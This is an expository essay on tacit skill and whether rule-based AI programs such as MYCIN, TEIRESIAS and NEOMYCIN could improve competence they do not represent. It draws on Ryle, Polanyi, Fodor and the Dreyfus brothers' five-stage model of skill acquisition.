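# Tacit skill and whether a program can improve competence it does not represent

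## Programs that reason about themselves, and the argument about tacit skill

Tacit skill is competence that a person shows in action but does not state, and may be unable to state. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, and an experienced physician's ability to recognize a disease is another. Such skill became a practical concern for artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s, because researchers were building programs from what experts could say about their own work. Some of these programs could also inspect and modify parts of themselves. If much of an expert's skill is never stated, how far could such a program improve itself, and could it improve anything beyond the part that somebody had written down?

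### Rules, interpreters and expert systems

An expert system is a program that gives expert-quality advice in a narrow field. A well-documented example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes two main parts of such a system: a knowledge base, which stores facts and associations about the subject, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them. Most of MYCIN's knowledge was written as production rules, which are instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

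Suppose a garage wants a program to advise drivers whose cars will not start, and a mechanic supplies three rules.

- Rule 1: IF the engine does not turn AND the headlights are dim, THEN conclude that the battery is flat.
- Rule 2: IF the battery is flat, THEN advise charging it.
- Rule 3: IF the engine does not turn, THEN advise replacing the starter motor.

The interpreter is the fixed part of the program that selects rules and carries them out. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe it at its simplest as a loop that repeatedly chooses a rule that fits the current store of facts and carries it out, which changes the store. The garage's interpreter reads the list from the top, uses the first matching rule it has not yet used, and stops once it has given advice. Suppose a driver reports that the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim. Rule 1 matches,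 and the interpreter adds "the battery is flat" to the facts. On the next pass Rule 2 matches, and the interpreter advises the driver to charge the battery.

MYCIN mostly ran the other way, from a goal back to the data. Starting from "what should the driver do?", an interpreter like MYCIN's would find Rule 2. Because that rule depends on the state of the battery, the interpreter would then find Rule 1, and only then ask about the headlights. It would also try Rule 3, because MYCIN's rules were inexact and its designers wanted all the evidence on a question before it settled on an answer.

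The order of the rules matters in the garage program. Rule 3 matches the driver's report from the start, so if it came first, the program would tell the driver to buy a starter motor. Of the six possible orders, the two that put Rule 3 last give the right advice about a flat battery, and the other four give the wrong advice. The mechanic put Rule 3 last because it makes sense to rule out a cheap, common fault before paying for an expensive repair. This reasoning affects what the program does, but none of the three rules expresses it.

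The same thing happened in MYCIN. In the concluding chapter of *TEIRESIAS* (1980), Randall Davis, who worked on the project, gives the example of a list of six rules whose partial ordering was crucial to the system's performance. Until shortly before Davis wrote, neither the program nor its documentation contained the principle behind the ordering or an explanation of what depended on it.

### The object level and the metalevel

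Davis wrote the program TEIRESIAS to help medical experts correct and extend MYCIN's knowledge. It relied on a distinction that Davis and Buchanan draw in *Meta-Level Knowledge* between knowledge about a subject, which belongs to the object level, and knowledge about that knowledge. The garage's three rules are at the object level, since they concern cars. The metalevel is the part of a program that reasons about the program's own reasoning, and a rule there might be: IF a rule advises an expensive repair, THEN try every other matching rule before it. With this meta-rule and a note of what each repair costs, the mechanic could list the rules in any order.

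MYCIN's own meta-rules were of this sort. One of them applied to patients with a pelvic abscess. It gave moderate support, 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, to trying rules that mentioned Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, before rules that mentioned gram-positive rods. The meta-rule identified those rules by description rather than by name, and the program searched the text of its rules for matches, so the meta-rule still worked after somebody edited those rules.

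To reason about its own rules, a program needs an explicit representation of them, meaning a separate structure that stands for the rules and that the program can read and use in reasoning. Maes, in *Computational reflection*, uses the term "self-representation" for all the structures in which a program describes aspects of itself. A program is reflective if its self-representation is linked to its workings, so that a change in either changes the other. Maes explains the link with a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the numbers that represent its position change, and if the program changes the numbers, the arm moves. A reflective program has the same two-way link with its representation of itself.

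Suppose the garage program's self-representation lists the conditions and conclusion of each rule. The program can add, delete or reword rules by editing this description. But if the description doesn't include the order of the rules, the program can't refer to that order or reason about whether it is a good one. This is an example of what Maes calls theory relativity, the principle that a reflective program can reason about and change itself only in the terms that its self-representation provides.

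### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that acting intelligently means considering true statements and then acting on them. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim that comes to mind. The opponent memorises them and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would not help, because he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot be reduced to knowing that certain things are true.

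Ryle held that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, so his conclusion does not imply that knowing how defies description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* adds that his target was the idea that special inner acts must accompany intelligent behaviour, and that his argument does not count against every theory of inner mental states. In a production system, the regress stops at the interpreter, which applies rules without consulting a further rule on how to apply them. So even in the garage program, the interpreter that acts on the rules is not itself an item in the knowledge base.

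Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, considered skill from the point of view of the person who has it. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his best-known remark, from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of cyclists who keep their balance with no idea, or a quite wrong idea, of how they do it. He allowed that studying their movements might reveal some of what they do, but his point was that they could ride before anyone had studied them.

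### The argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus, who worked in operations research, made the stronger claim that experts' skill is not a store of rules at all. Combined with Maes's account of reflection, this claim leads to an argument about what self-describing symbolic programs could do. Symbolic programs hold their knowledge as readable statements, such as production rules. In this argument, the "articulated fraction" is the part of a system's competence that is explicitly represented where the metalevel can reach it.

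1. Much expert competence does not take the form of rules.
2. A reflective program can change only what its self-representation names.
3. In symbolic programs the self-representation held only what somebody had stated.
4. So these programs could improve only the articulated fraction of their competence.

This argument is a reconstruction from two literatures, one on human skill and one on reflective programs, and no single work appears to state it in full. Davis comes closest in the concluding chapter of *TEIRESIAS*, where he considers how completely a program could explain and change its own behaviour. For MYCIN and TEIRESIAS together, that depended on how much of the knowledge was in rules. The program could not explain behaviour that came from anywhere else. However, Davis did not use the Dreyfus brothers' claim about experts, which would extend this limitation from one system to programs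 in general.

Premise 1 is the most contested. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, hold that experts have met so many situations that each new one normally calls up a suitable response, with no rule in between. They admit that no argument in principle shows that the brain does not store its examples as abstract rules, but they argue that no experiment supports the idea. By contrast, the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in a passage that Davis and King quote, confess to a "strong premonition" that human thinking is organised much like a production system. Davis and King thought the question open.

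The argument needs only the weaker claim that much expert competence goes unstated, and Polanyi's examples support that without any theory of how the brain stores it. Even if Newell and Simon were right that the mechanic's skill consists of rules, the garage would still get only the three that the mechanic could state in the conversation.

Premise 2 follows closely from how reflection works, but it is easy to overstate. A program may be able to work around what it cannot change. If the garage program had Rule 3 wrongly at the top and no access to the order of its rules, it could still add "AND the headlights are not dim" to Rule 3, and drivers with flat batteries would again get the right advice. But the principle of trying cheap repairs first would still be missing from the program, so every new rule about an expensive repair would need its own patch. The premise also covers only the changes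 that a program makes through its self-description. A program that adjusts some numbers after each success or failure may get better without describing anything, and the argument does not rule that out.

TEIRESIAS is a partial exception to premise 3. Davis and Buchanan describe how it built "rule models", statistical summaries of which conditions tended to appear together in the rules on a given topic. Their example is an investment adviser, which they made by replacing MYCIN's medical terms with financial ones. An expert types in a rule about clients who are in the 50% tax bracket and follow the market closely. The program replies that most rules that mention those two things also mention the client's investing experience, and offers to write the missing clause. No expert had stated that regularity. TEIRESIAS computed it from the existing rules and recomputed it as new ones came in. The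 premise still holds in a weaker form, in which "stated" includes whatever a program can work out from statements, because the summaries used only attributes that people had already defined, such as tax bracket and experience, and drew only on rules that people had already supplied.

### Two readings of the conclusion

The word "competence" in step 4 is ambiguous. It can mean what the program can do, or what the human expert can do and the program was supposed to copy. On the access reading, the program had unstated competence but could not reach it to improve it. On the supply reading, the program never had the unstated part of human competence, because nobody could write it in. Davis comes close to this distinction in *TEIRESIAS*. He takes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, the idea that some of a program's knowledge is "compiled", so that the program can use it but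 cannot take it apart, and he adds that knowledge might also "simply be absent".

The garage program shows that the two readings predict different things. The first example is the order of the rules, with Rule 3 again at the top. If we extend the program's self-representation to include this order, and the program later learns which of its advice was right, it can try the six orders on past cases and keep one of the two that work. Nobody has to tell it anything new about cars or repair costs. The access reading predicts that a fuller self-description would have let real programs improve in this way.

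Now suppose two cars have bright headlights but engines that do not turn. One has a worn starter motor and the other a loose cable. The mechanic turns the key, listens, and can tell which fault each car has, but cannot say what in the sound reveals it. The two drivers give identical reports, so the program starts from the same facts for both cars. However its rules are ordered, or reworded in terms of engines and headlights, it will give the same advice for both, and that advice will be wrong for at least one. Giving the program access to every line of its own code would not help. It needs something from outside, perhaps a mechanic who finds words for the sound, or a microphone and many cases with known faults. If the supply reading is right, most of the gap between symbolic programs and human experts was of this kind, and better self-description would have done little to close it.

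Both readings can be true of one program, each for a different part of what it lacked, and MYCIN offers some evidence for each. It had rules that referred to the state of its own knowledge. Maes cites one which concluded that nothing was interfering with a patient's bleeding if the program did not know of anything that was. Such a rule is safe only after the program has tried all the ordinary rules on the question. According to *TEIRESIAS*, this restriction began as an obscure piece of code in the control structure, moved to a separate function, and ended up as a meta-rule, which the program could explain and a user could change with the ordinary rule editor. That favours the access reading, because the program had applied the restriction all along and no medical knowledge was added. The support is modest, because people made the changes, and the result was easier explanation and editing,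 not a program that improved its own diagnoses.

On the other side, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules, which link findings to possible diagnoses, are condensed from underlying models of disease and can be justified only by appeal to those models. A program with such rules would not find their justification by searching them.

The ordering of MYCIN's rules falls somewhere between the two, because the program contained the order but not the reason for it. Davis compares MYCIN to a person who has memorized a list without learning why the items come in that order. With access to the list, such a program could shuffle the rules and keep the order that scored best, much as the garage program could, but it would have no principle for deciding where to put a new rule.

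## What it means for competence to be unstated

A mechanic can recognize a fault by its sound without having words for the sound, and a program can try its rules in a good order without having any structure that represents the principle behind the order. These are two kinds of unstated competence. Writers on skill call both "tacit", and sometimes also use the word for the stronger idea that a skill cannot be described at all.

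### Three senses of "tacit"

Competence can be unstated in three senses. It is unsayable if the person or program that has it cannot put it into words. It is unrepresented if no separate structure inside that person or program stands for it. It is indescribable if nobody could write a description that captures it, however much they studied it.

Psychologists usually ask whether a person can put a competence into words, which David Kirsh describes in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* (2009) as the prevailing way to distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge. Computer scientists more often ask whether the competence is represented. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a standard from Brian Cantwell Smith, who hypothesises that an intelligent machine contains parts that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows. He also hypothesises that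 these same parts help cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

A principle must meet both halves of Smith's standard to count as represented. Suppose a programmer types the comment "try cheap repairs first" beside the garage program's rules. Any reader can understand the comment, but the program still doesn't represent the principle, because the interpreter skips comments and deleting this one would not change what the program does.

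A program can represent competence that it cannot state. If the garage program had no routine for printing its rules, it could not report them, but each rule would still be stored in memory as a separate structure and control the advice. People can also describe competence that a program does not represent. For example, no structure in the garage program stands for the principle of trying cheap repairs first, although the principle is easy to put into words.

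Showing that a skill cannot be described is much harder. A mechanic's failure to describe a sound is evidence about that mechanic, but the claim covers every possible description, including those nobody has tried. Whether a skill can be described also depends on what the description is for. A complete record of the mechanic's nerve cells might let a physiologist predict the diagnosis but be useless to an apprentice.

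The argument about reflective programs relies on a weaker assumption than this. The supply reading requires only competence that experts cannot put into words, and the access reading requires only competence that no structure in the program represents.

### The cyclist's formula

Polanyi's example of the cyclist shows how much the three claims can differ. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave a rule that cyclists obey when they keep their balance: for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

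The rule follows from simple mechanics. Treat the bicycle and rider as a single mass *m*, at a distance *h* from the point where the tyres touch the ground, leaning at an angle θ from the vertical. They move at speed *v* around a circle of radius *r*. Gravity tends to tip them inward with a turning effect of *mgh* sin θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. From the rider's point of view, the turn tends to tip them outward with an effect of (*mv*²/*r*)*h* cos θ. They stay balanced when the two are equal. The mass and the distance cancel, which leaves

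tan θ = *v*²/(*gr*), or *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan θ).

A cyclist who leans 5 degrees at 5 metres per second has to follow a circle with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed and the same lean, the radius falls to about 7 metres.

Most cyclists could not state this rule, so it is unsayable for them, but it is not indescribable, since Polanyi described it. Whether it is also unrepresented remains open. The formula cannot settle this, because an object can follow a formula without storing it, as a planet does in its orbit. A cyclist's nervous system might hold quantities that stand for speed, lean and radius, or the cyclist might just have a habit of steering into the fall. The path could fit the formula in either case.

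Polanyi added that the rule would not help anyone to ride. A cyclist cannot work out the right curvature in time, and one who did would still fall off, because the formula leaves out factors that matter in practice. The derivation above covers only a steady turn, with no wind or bumps, and does not cover how to enter the turn. An engineer with sensors and a fast computer might still build a steering controller around a fuller version of the same equation, so a correct description that is useless to one system can be useful to another.

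### Explicit for whom?

In *Styles of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1983) sorted the information in a system into three kinds. Information is explicit if the system contains, in the place where it matters, a physical structure that expresses it, such as a formula, and a mechanism that can read that structure. Information is implicit if the explicit information logically implies it. Information is tacit if the system is built to act appropriately without containing any formula for it. One of Dennett's examples is a pocket calculator, which gives correct sums although the truths of arithmetic are not written inside it.

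The garage program has all three. Rules 1 and 2 are explicit. Together they imply that a driver whose engine does not turn and whose headlights are dim should charge the battery, so that advice is implicit. The preference for cheap repairs is tacit. Dennett's "tacit" therefore means roughly what "unrepresented" means here, and a competence can be tacit in his sense whether or not anyone can put it into words.

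Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that whether information is explicit depends on how easily the system can get at it and use it, not on whether a formula is present. A printed telephone directory in alphabetical order pairs each name with a number in plain type, so by Dennett's test both are explicit. But a person who has a number and wants to know whose it is may have to read the whole book. By Kirsh's test, the directory makes the number of a given person much more explicit than the owner of a given number. On this view, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on who is using the information and what for.

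*Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes a compromise between what Kirsh called the structural and the process views. It still requires some structure to be present, but treats explicitness as a continuous scale. This compromise suits the question of self-improvement because a metalevel needs both a structure it can edit and a way to find the right one without too much computation. A program that can read and edit its own code has access to the text, but it may not represent what a given line contributes to performance and why. If working that out from the code would take years of computing, the information is hardly explicit for the program, even though the code contains every symbol it needs.

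### The regress of rules

Could a program have no tacit competence at all, with everything it does laid down in a rule? Two old arguments suggest that it could not. The first is a short comic dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), by Lewis Carroll. The Tortoise takes three steps from a proof by the Greek geometer Euclid and has Achilles write them in his notebook:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
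- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it down, and still does not accept Z, since somebody might accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from them. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he needs E, which adds D to the list of conditions. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million more to come.

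The statements Achilles adds are all true, but he goes wrong by treating the step from premises to conclusion as another premise. Ryle retells the puzzle with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise, and concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, rather than "possessing a bit of extra information".

The second argument is Ryle's, and the chess player who always needs one more maxim is a case of it:

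1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule.
2. Considering rules is itself something that people do well or badly. To do it intelligently, they must first consider another rule, about which rules to consider.
3. The same holds for that rule, and so on, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle compares it to a world in which people can get money only by borrowing it, where nobody would have any to lend. He adds a second regress, about the gap between considering a rule and carrying it out. If thinking and doing are as different as the theory assumes, some go-between has to both understand the rule and start the action. That go-between would contain the same gap and so need another go-between.

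Hertzberg (2023) concludes in *Acting Automatically* that people must be able to use at least some skills without instructions to guide them. Likewise, every program that follows rules has some competence that its rules do not state, and adding more rules does not change this. Suppose a programmer writes a Rule 0 that states how the garage's interpreter chooses between rules: IF several rules match, THEN use the highest. Something still has to detect that several rules match, apply Rule 0 and act on the result. A Rule 00 covering those steps would also need something to apply it.

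However, the regress argument does not show that any particular competence must stay unstated. A programmer can write out whatever the interpreter does at one level as rules for a lower-level interpreter. Some competence remains unstated each time, but it need not be the same one, and it can be as simple as matching symbols and fetching the next instruction. The argument leaves open how much of itself a reflective program can make explicit. It also does not support Dreyfus's argument that experts do not follow rules, because an expert could follow ten thousand rules and need only a simple mechanism to apply them.

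### The intellectualist reply

Intellectualism is the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Jerry Fodor (1968), a philosopher of psychology, defended a version of it in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*. He imagined a little man in a person's head who is responsible for tying the person's shoes. The little man takes down a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and follows its instructions. If an instruction is complicated, he looks up another set that breaks it into simpler ones. This continues until he reaches elementary operations, which the nervous system performs without further instructions, so the theory no longer needs the little man.

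This account also allows for people who cannot say how they do what they do. Their nervous systems may follow instructions that they cannot report, in which case the skill is represented even though they cannot put it into words. Ryle had already called a move of this kind a "shuffle". He objected that if people know the rules only "implicitly", it remains unexplained how someone could have that knowledge and still perform like a fool. Fodor's elementary operations partly answer this objection, because performance depends on machinery as well as instructions, and the machinery can be missing or faulty.

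It is harder to show that people really contain such instructions. Fodor suggested that if the best simulation of a person works by following certain rules, we may credit the person with tacit knowledge of them. But different rules can produce the same behaviour. One calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table, and both would give the same answers. Timing and patterns of error can help to tell them apart, but a successful simulation alone cannot.

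In *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) replied to Ryle differently, by denying that using knowledge always requires a separate act of considering it. A person who opens a door uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open it, normally without thinking about it. If using knowledge need not involve an extra intelligent act, the regress does not start.

In "Knowing How", Stanley and Williamson argue that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of that way practically. They added the second condition because someone who cannot ride might watch a cyclist, be told "that is a way for you to do it", and correctly believe it. The account therefore depends heavily on what it is to think of a way of riding practically, which is difficult to explain without appealing to the ability to ride.

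Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, programmers still face the practical problem. Hannah may know a true proposition about how to ride, but if the best she can offer is "like this", they have nothing to type. Ryle's central point also survives in both replies in a reduced form, which is that a list of statements does nothing without a mechanism that puts it to use. Fodor needs operations that happen without instructions, and Stanley and Williamson need knowledge to guide action without a further act of applying it.

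### The order of clauses in MYCIN

The regress guarantees only a small amount of unstated competence. MYCIN had a good deal more. William Clancey found it when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. His analysis appeared in 1983, and Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives an edited version. One of the rules he took apart reads, slightly simplified:

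IF
1. the infection is meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

THEN there is evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but it controlled the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN worked through the clauses in sequence, and whenever it lacked the answer to one, it looked for it before moving on. Because clause 4 comes before clause 5, MYCIN never asked whether a child was an alcoholic. If somebody swapped the two clauses, the rule would support the same conclusions about the same patients, but the program would start asking whether children were alcoholics.

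Clause 4 serves only to prevent a silly question. The medical link is between alcoholism and the bacterium, since alcoholics tend to breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs. Nothing in MYCIN distinguished clause 4 from the clause that supplied this evidence.

Across the whole rule set, clauses like 1 and 3 made MYCIN determine whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then which bacterium was responsible. No rule expressed this strategy of working from the general to the specific. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN* (1981), point out that MYCIN did not even contain the fact that *Diplococcus pneumoniae* is a bacterium. Clause 2 reflected another unstated principle. A companion rule for patients with laboratory evidence gave alcoholism less weight. Forty such pairs of rules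 relied on the general idea that circumstantial evidence still counts for something when there is laboratory evidence.

*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey 1986) describes a session that shows the trouble this caused. A student suggested that a 34-year-old patient's infection might be due to *Neisseria*, citing the patient's age. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this. MYCIN did have a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55, but other clauses of that rule were still unsettled, so MYCIN had not drawn the conclusion, and GUIDON had no way to identify age as the clause that mattered. In Kirsh's terms, the interpreter could easily use the roles of the clauses but the tutor could not access them, although both programs were working from the same text.

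Some regularities in the program's behaviour were accidental rather than hidden expertise. According to Clancey, MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which reflected only when people had entered them. As a result, its questions could jump between topics. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, then about three unrelated matters, and then whether the patient's spleen had been removed, although alcoholism and the loss of the spleen both pointed to *Diplococcus*. Davis's list of six rules, whose order was crucial, was evidently an exception. A metalevel with access to all of this text would have found no mark distinguishing the meaningful orderings from the accidental ones.

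NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger's successor to MYCIN, stated separately what MYCIN's clauses had combined. A hierarchy recorded which diseases were kinds of others. "Screening" rules held facts such as the link between age and alcoholism, so that other rules did not have to repeat them. The strategy went into meta-rules that contained no medical terms. One was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When considering bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the causes labeled "unusual", found three groups of bacteria, and investigated each in turn. By 1986, Clancey counted 75 meta-rules, which used about 170 relations.

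NEOMYCIN could therefore explain a question by its purpose in the diagnosis, where MYCIN could only cite the rule it was trying. The strategy could also be reused outside medicine, and Clancey and a colleague applied a generalized version of the system to faults in metal casting. These were gains in explanation, teaching and reuse, and Clancey does not report that diagnoses became more accurate. He grants that MYCIN solved its usual problems well without this knowledge, and expects the benefit to come in unusual cases. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A doctor who knows that the rule exists because the drug discolours growing teeth can break it when the infection might kill the child.

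People stated the strategy, and it took them many hours with those who had originally written the rules. This suggests the rule writers could state much of what they had left out once somebody asked the right questions. NEOMYCIN also added to what MYCIN had contained. Its designers studied how a physician, Tim Beckett, taught students to ask general questions before narrowing down, and they gave the program a new strategy in which early findings suggest diseases to investigate. So NEOMYCIN partly made MYCIN's own competence explicit and partly supplied competence that MYCIN had lacked.

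Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wondered whether a separate rule that young children are probably not alcoholics was any more explicit than a well-placed clause, since MYCIN did not understand what alcoholism was. Kirsh's test offers a reasonable answer. The separate rule is more explicit because it is available to every other rule that mentions alcoholism, to the tutor and to a program that explains questions, while only the interpreter could use the position of the clause.

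Clancey also came to think that explicitness has drawbacks. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule to ask general questions first. If its designers replaced this rule with the exact conditions that determine when asking them is a good idea, such as being in a hurry, the program would have to check those conditions every time. It might then fail to ask a general question in a situation the designers had not foreseen.

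NEOMYCIN also had unstated competence. Clancey writes that there is "apparently no end to this criticism". Its meta-rules used several different variable names for the disease under consideration, and the program did not record that they all referred to the same kind of thing. This made no difference to diagnosis, but it prevented another program from explaining the meta-rules as intended. His colleague Conrad Bock went further and rewrote the interpreter itself as rules in a logic language, but those rules needed their own interpreter. The program became about ten times slower and the procedure too obscure to maintain, so the group went back to the original interpreter.

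## Dreyfus's argument that experts do not follow rules

Clancey and his colleagues needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to recover what the rules had left out. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought such efforts would always fall short, because an expert's skill does not consist of rules, even forgotten ones. They based this view on an account of how adults learn a skill from instruction.

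### The five stages

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) summarizes the version of the model in *Mind over Machine*, the 1986 book he wrote with his brother. One of its examples is learning to drive.

A novice driver learns rules based on features that can be recognized without driving experience, such as the number on the speedometer. One rule is to shift into second gear when the needle reaches 10 miles an hour. This rule works badly on a hill or in a heavily loaded car, where shifting too soon makes the engine stall.

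An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to tell when one is racing or straining. Dreyfus holds that no list of features captures this difference, so the learner has to pick it up from examples. The instructor can now give maxims, such as "shift up when the engine sounds as if it is racing", which are useless to anyone who has not learned the sound.

By the stage of competence, drivers notice more than they can attend to. They cope by choosing a plan, or "perspective", which determines what matters and what they can ignore. On a curved exit ramp, a competent driver thinks about speed, not gears. He considers the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, and may conclude that he is going too fast. He then has to decide whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. He would like rules for choosing a plan, but there are more kinds of situation than anyone can name, so he has to choose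 without knowing whether he is right, and he begins to feel responsible for the result.

A proficient driver sees what matters without having to choose a perspective or apply rules, but she still needs rules to decide what to do. On a wet curve, she feels at once that the car is going too fast, then works out how to respond. An expert driver lifts her foot off the accelerator without consulting rules. Dreyfus's explanation is that, with enough experience, the brain divides situations that once seemed alike into smaller classes, each with its own response.

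The 1980 report by Dreyfus and Dreyfus also has five stages, but it divides them differently.

| What the performer does | 1980 report | *Mind over Machine* |
|---|---|---|
| Applies rules to features that anyone can recognize | Novice | Novice |
| Recognizes aspects learned from examples | Competence | Advanced beginner |
| Chooses a plan that determines what matters | No separate stage | Competence |
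| Sees what matters, then works out what to do | Proficiency | Proficiency |
| Sees what to do | Expertise | Expertise |
| Becomes absorbed and stops monitoring the performance | Mastery | No separate stage |

A "competent" pilot in the 1980 report is therefore roughly an advanced beginner in the book. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) treats moments of absorption as part of expertise and uses "mastery" for a sixth stage, in which people deliberately go beyond what normally works.

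The brothers based their stages on descriptions rather than experiments. For the 1980 report, they used an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, a psychologist's work on how chess players see the board, interviews with pilots, and flight manuals. They distrusted laboratory studies because they thought these removed the familiar context that skill depends on.

Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, argue that the evidence for distinct stages is poor, because people can be expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. They add that physics experts solve problems at an abstract level and novices at a concrete one, whereas the Dreyfus brothers describe a move from abstract rules to concrete cases. Rousse and Dreyfus accept that people move back and forth between stages. This makes the stages more plausible as ways of handling particular situations, but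 less plausible as a sequence that each person goes through once.

### The argument against expert systems

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, use the model to explain why the builders of expert systems had so much trouble. Their main opponent is Edward Feigenbaum, who developed DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of chemical compounds. He believed that experts build up a stock of working rules, which a programmer can extract. The brothers' argument can be set out in five steps:

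1. To build an expert system, somebody has to get an expert's rules and program them.
2. In familiar situations, experts do not apply rules. They respond to thousands of kinds of situation that they have learned to tell apart.
3. Experts who have to state rules therefore fall back on those they learned as beginners.
4. A computer with a beginner's rules can outdo a human beginner, because it is faster, more accurate and able to store more facts. But it lacks what the expert learned from experience.
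5. So an expert system can be competent at best.

Step 3 reverses the usual explanation of why experts struggle to state their rules. The brothers think that experts remember rules they have stopped using, whereas Feigenbaum thought that the rules had become automatic, like the steps for tying a shoe, so experts could not remember the rules they were using. Feigenbaum found that when he suggested a rule to experts, they would agree with it and then add that, after enough cases, you see that it isn't true. He worried that their knowledge would turn into "ten thousand special cases", which the brothers think it had been all along.

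The brothers' 1980 report cites a study that bears on step 3. Judges in an experiment on bail and sentencing followed the published guidelines, but when researchers observed them unobtrusively in court, the same judges relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. So what experts do in an experiment can be a poor guide to what they do at work. But the judges' courtroom habit can easily be stated as a rule, such as "follow the probation officer's recommendation", so they may have been following an unofficial rule.

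The work on NEOMYCIN suggests that step 3 is too strong. NEOMYCIN's designers obtained a diagnostic strategy from MYCIN's developers that the original rules did not express, so experts can sometimes explain more than they do at first.

The brothers also claimed, more broadly, that programs could not reach expert level in games like chess without intuition. Gobet and Chassy answer that Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and Logistello beat the world Othello champion. They add that human intuition can be surprisingly weak. Textbooks treat the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook as elementary, yet world-class grandmasters took, on average, four times as long to win it as the best line of play required. These results refute the broader claim but not step 3, because the programs relied on searching through possible moves and did not have to get their skill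 from an expert's account of it.

### Rules that describe behaviour and rules that produce it

The claim that experts do not follow rules can mean that nothing inside them both represents a rule and causes their actions. It can also mean that nobody could write down rules that pick out the actions they take in each situation.

Stuart Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, gives the example of an expert baseball outfielder, who adjusts his speed and direction according to the angle at which he sees a fly ball. His brain does not need to calculate where the ball will land. A formula might describe how he runs, but as with the cyclist's formula, that would not mean his brain contains it.

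The brothers deny that experts follow either kind of rule. In *System 0*, Stuart Dreyfus argues that the rules experts give when questioned do not correctly explain what the experts do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, go further and hold that expertise consists of changes in the brain that nobody can describe above the level of nerve cells.

Whether rules produce an expert's behaviour matters less for building programs than one might expect, because a program does not have to work the way the expert does. If ten thousand rules described how an expert driver brakes, a program with those rules would brake in the right places, even if the driver's brain contained none of them. The difficulty would be getting the rules, because the driver could not dictate them. A program might be able to work them out from records of driving.

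### Julio Kaplan's games

The brothers' best-known evidence comes from chess. Excellent players can choose a move in 5 to 10 seconds, and the brothers say they do so without serious loss of quality. To test whether such players still analyse positions in that time, Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international master (the rank below grandmaster), play at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker, master-level opponent. While playing, Kaplan added up numbers he heard at about one per second. He "more than held his own" over a series of games, and the brothers concluded that he could play fluently while the sums occupied his analytical mind.

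Gobet and Chassy object that the brothers' account leaves out how much stronger Kaplan was than his opponent, whether he played differently when he was not adding, and how the unusual setting affected the opponent. Suppose Kaplan normally scored 75% against this player at five seconds a move, and 60% while adding. He would still have more than held his own, even though adding made him a good deal weaker. The experiment also had only one subject, who may have had time to think about the game between numbers.

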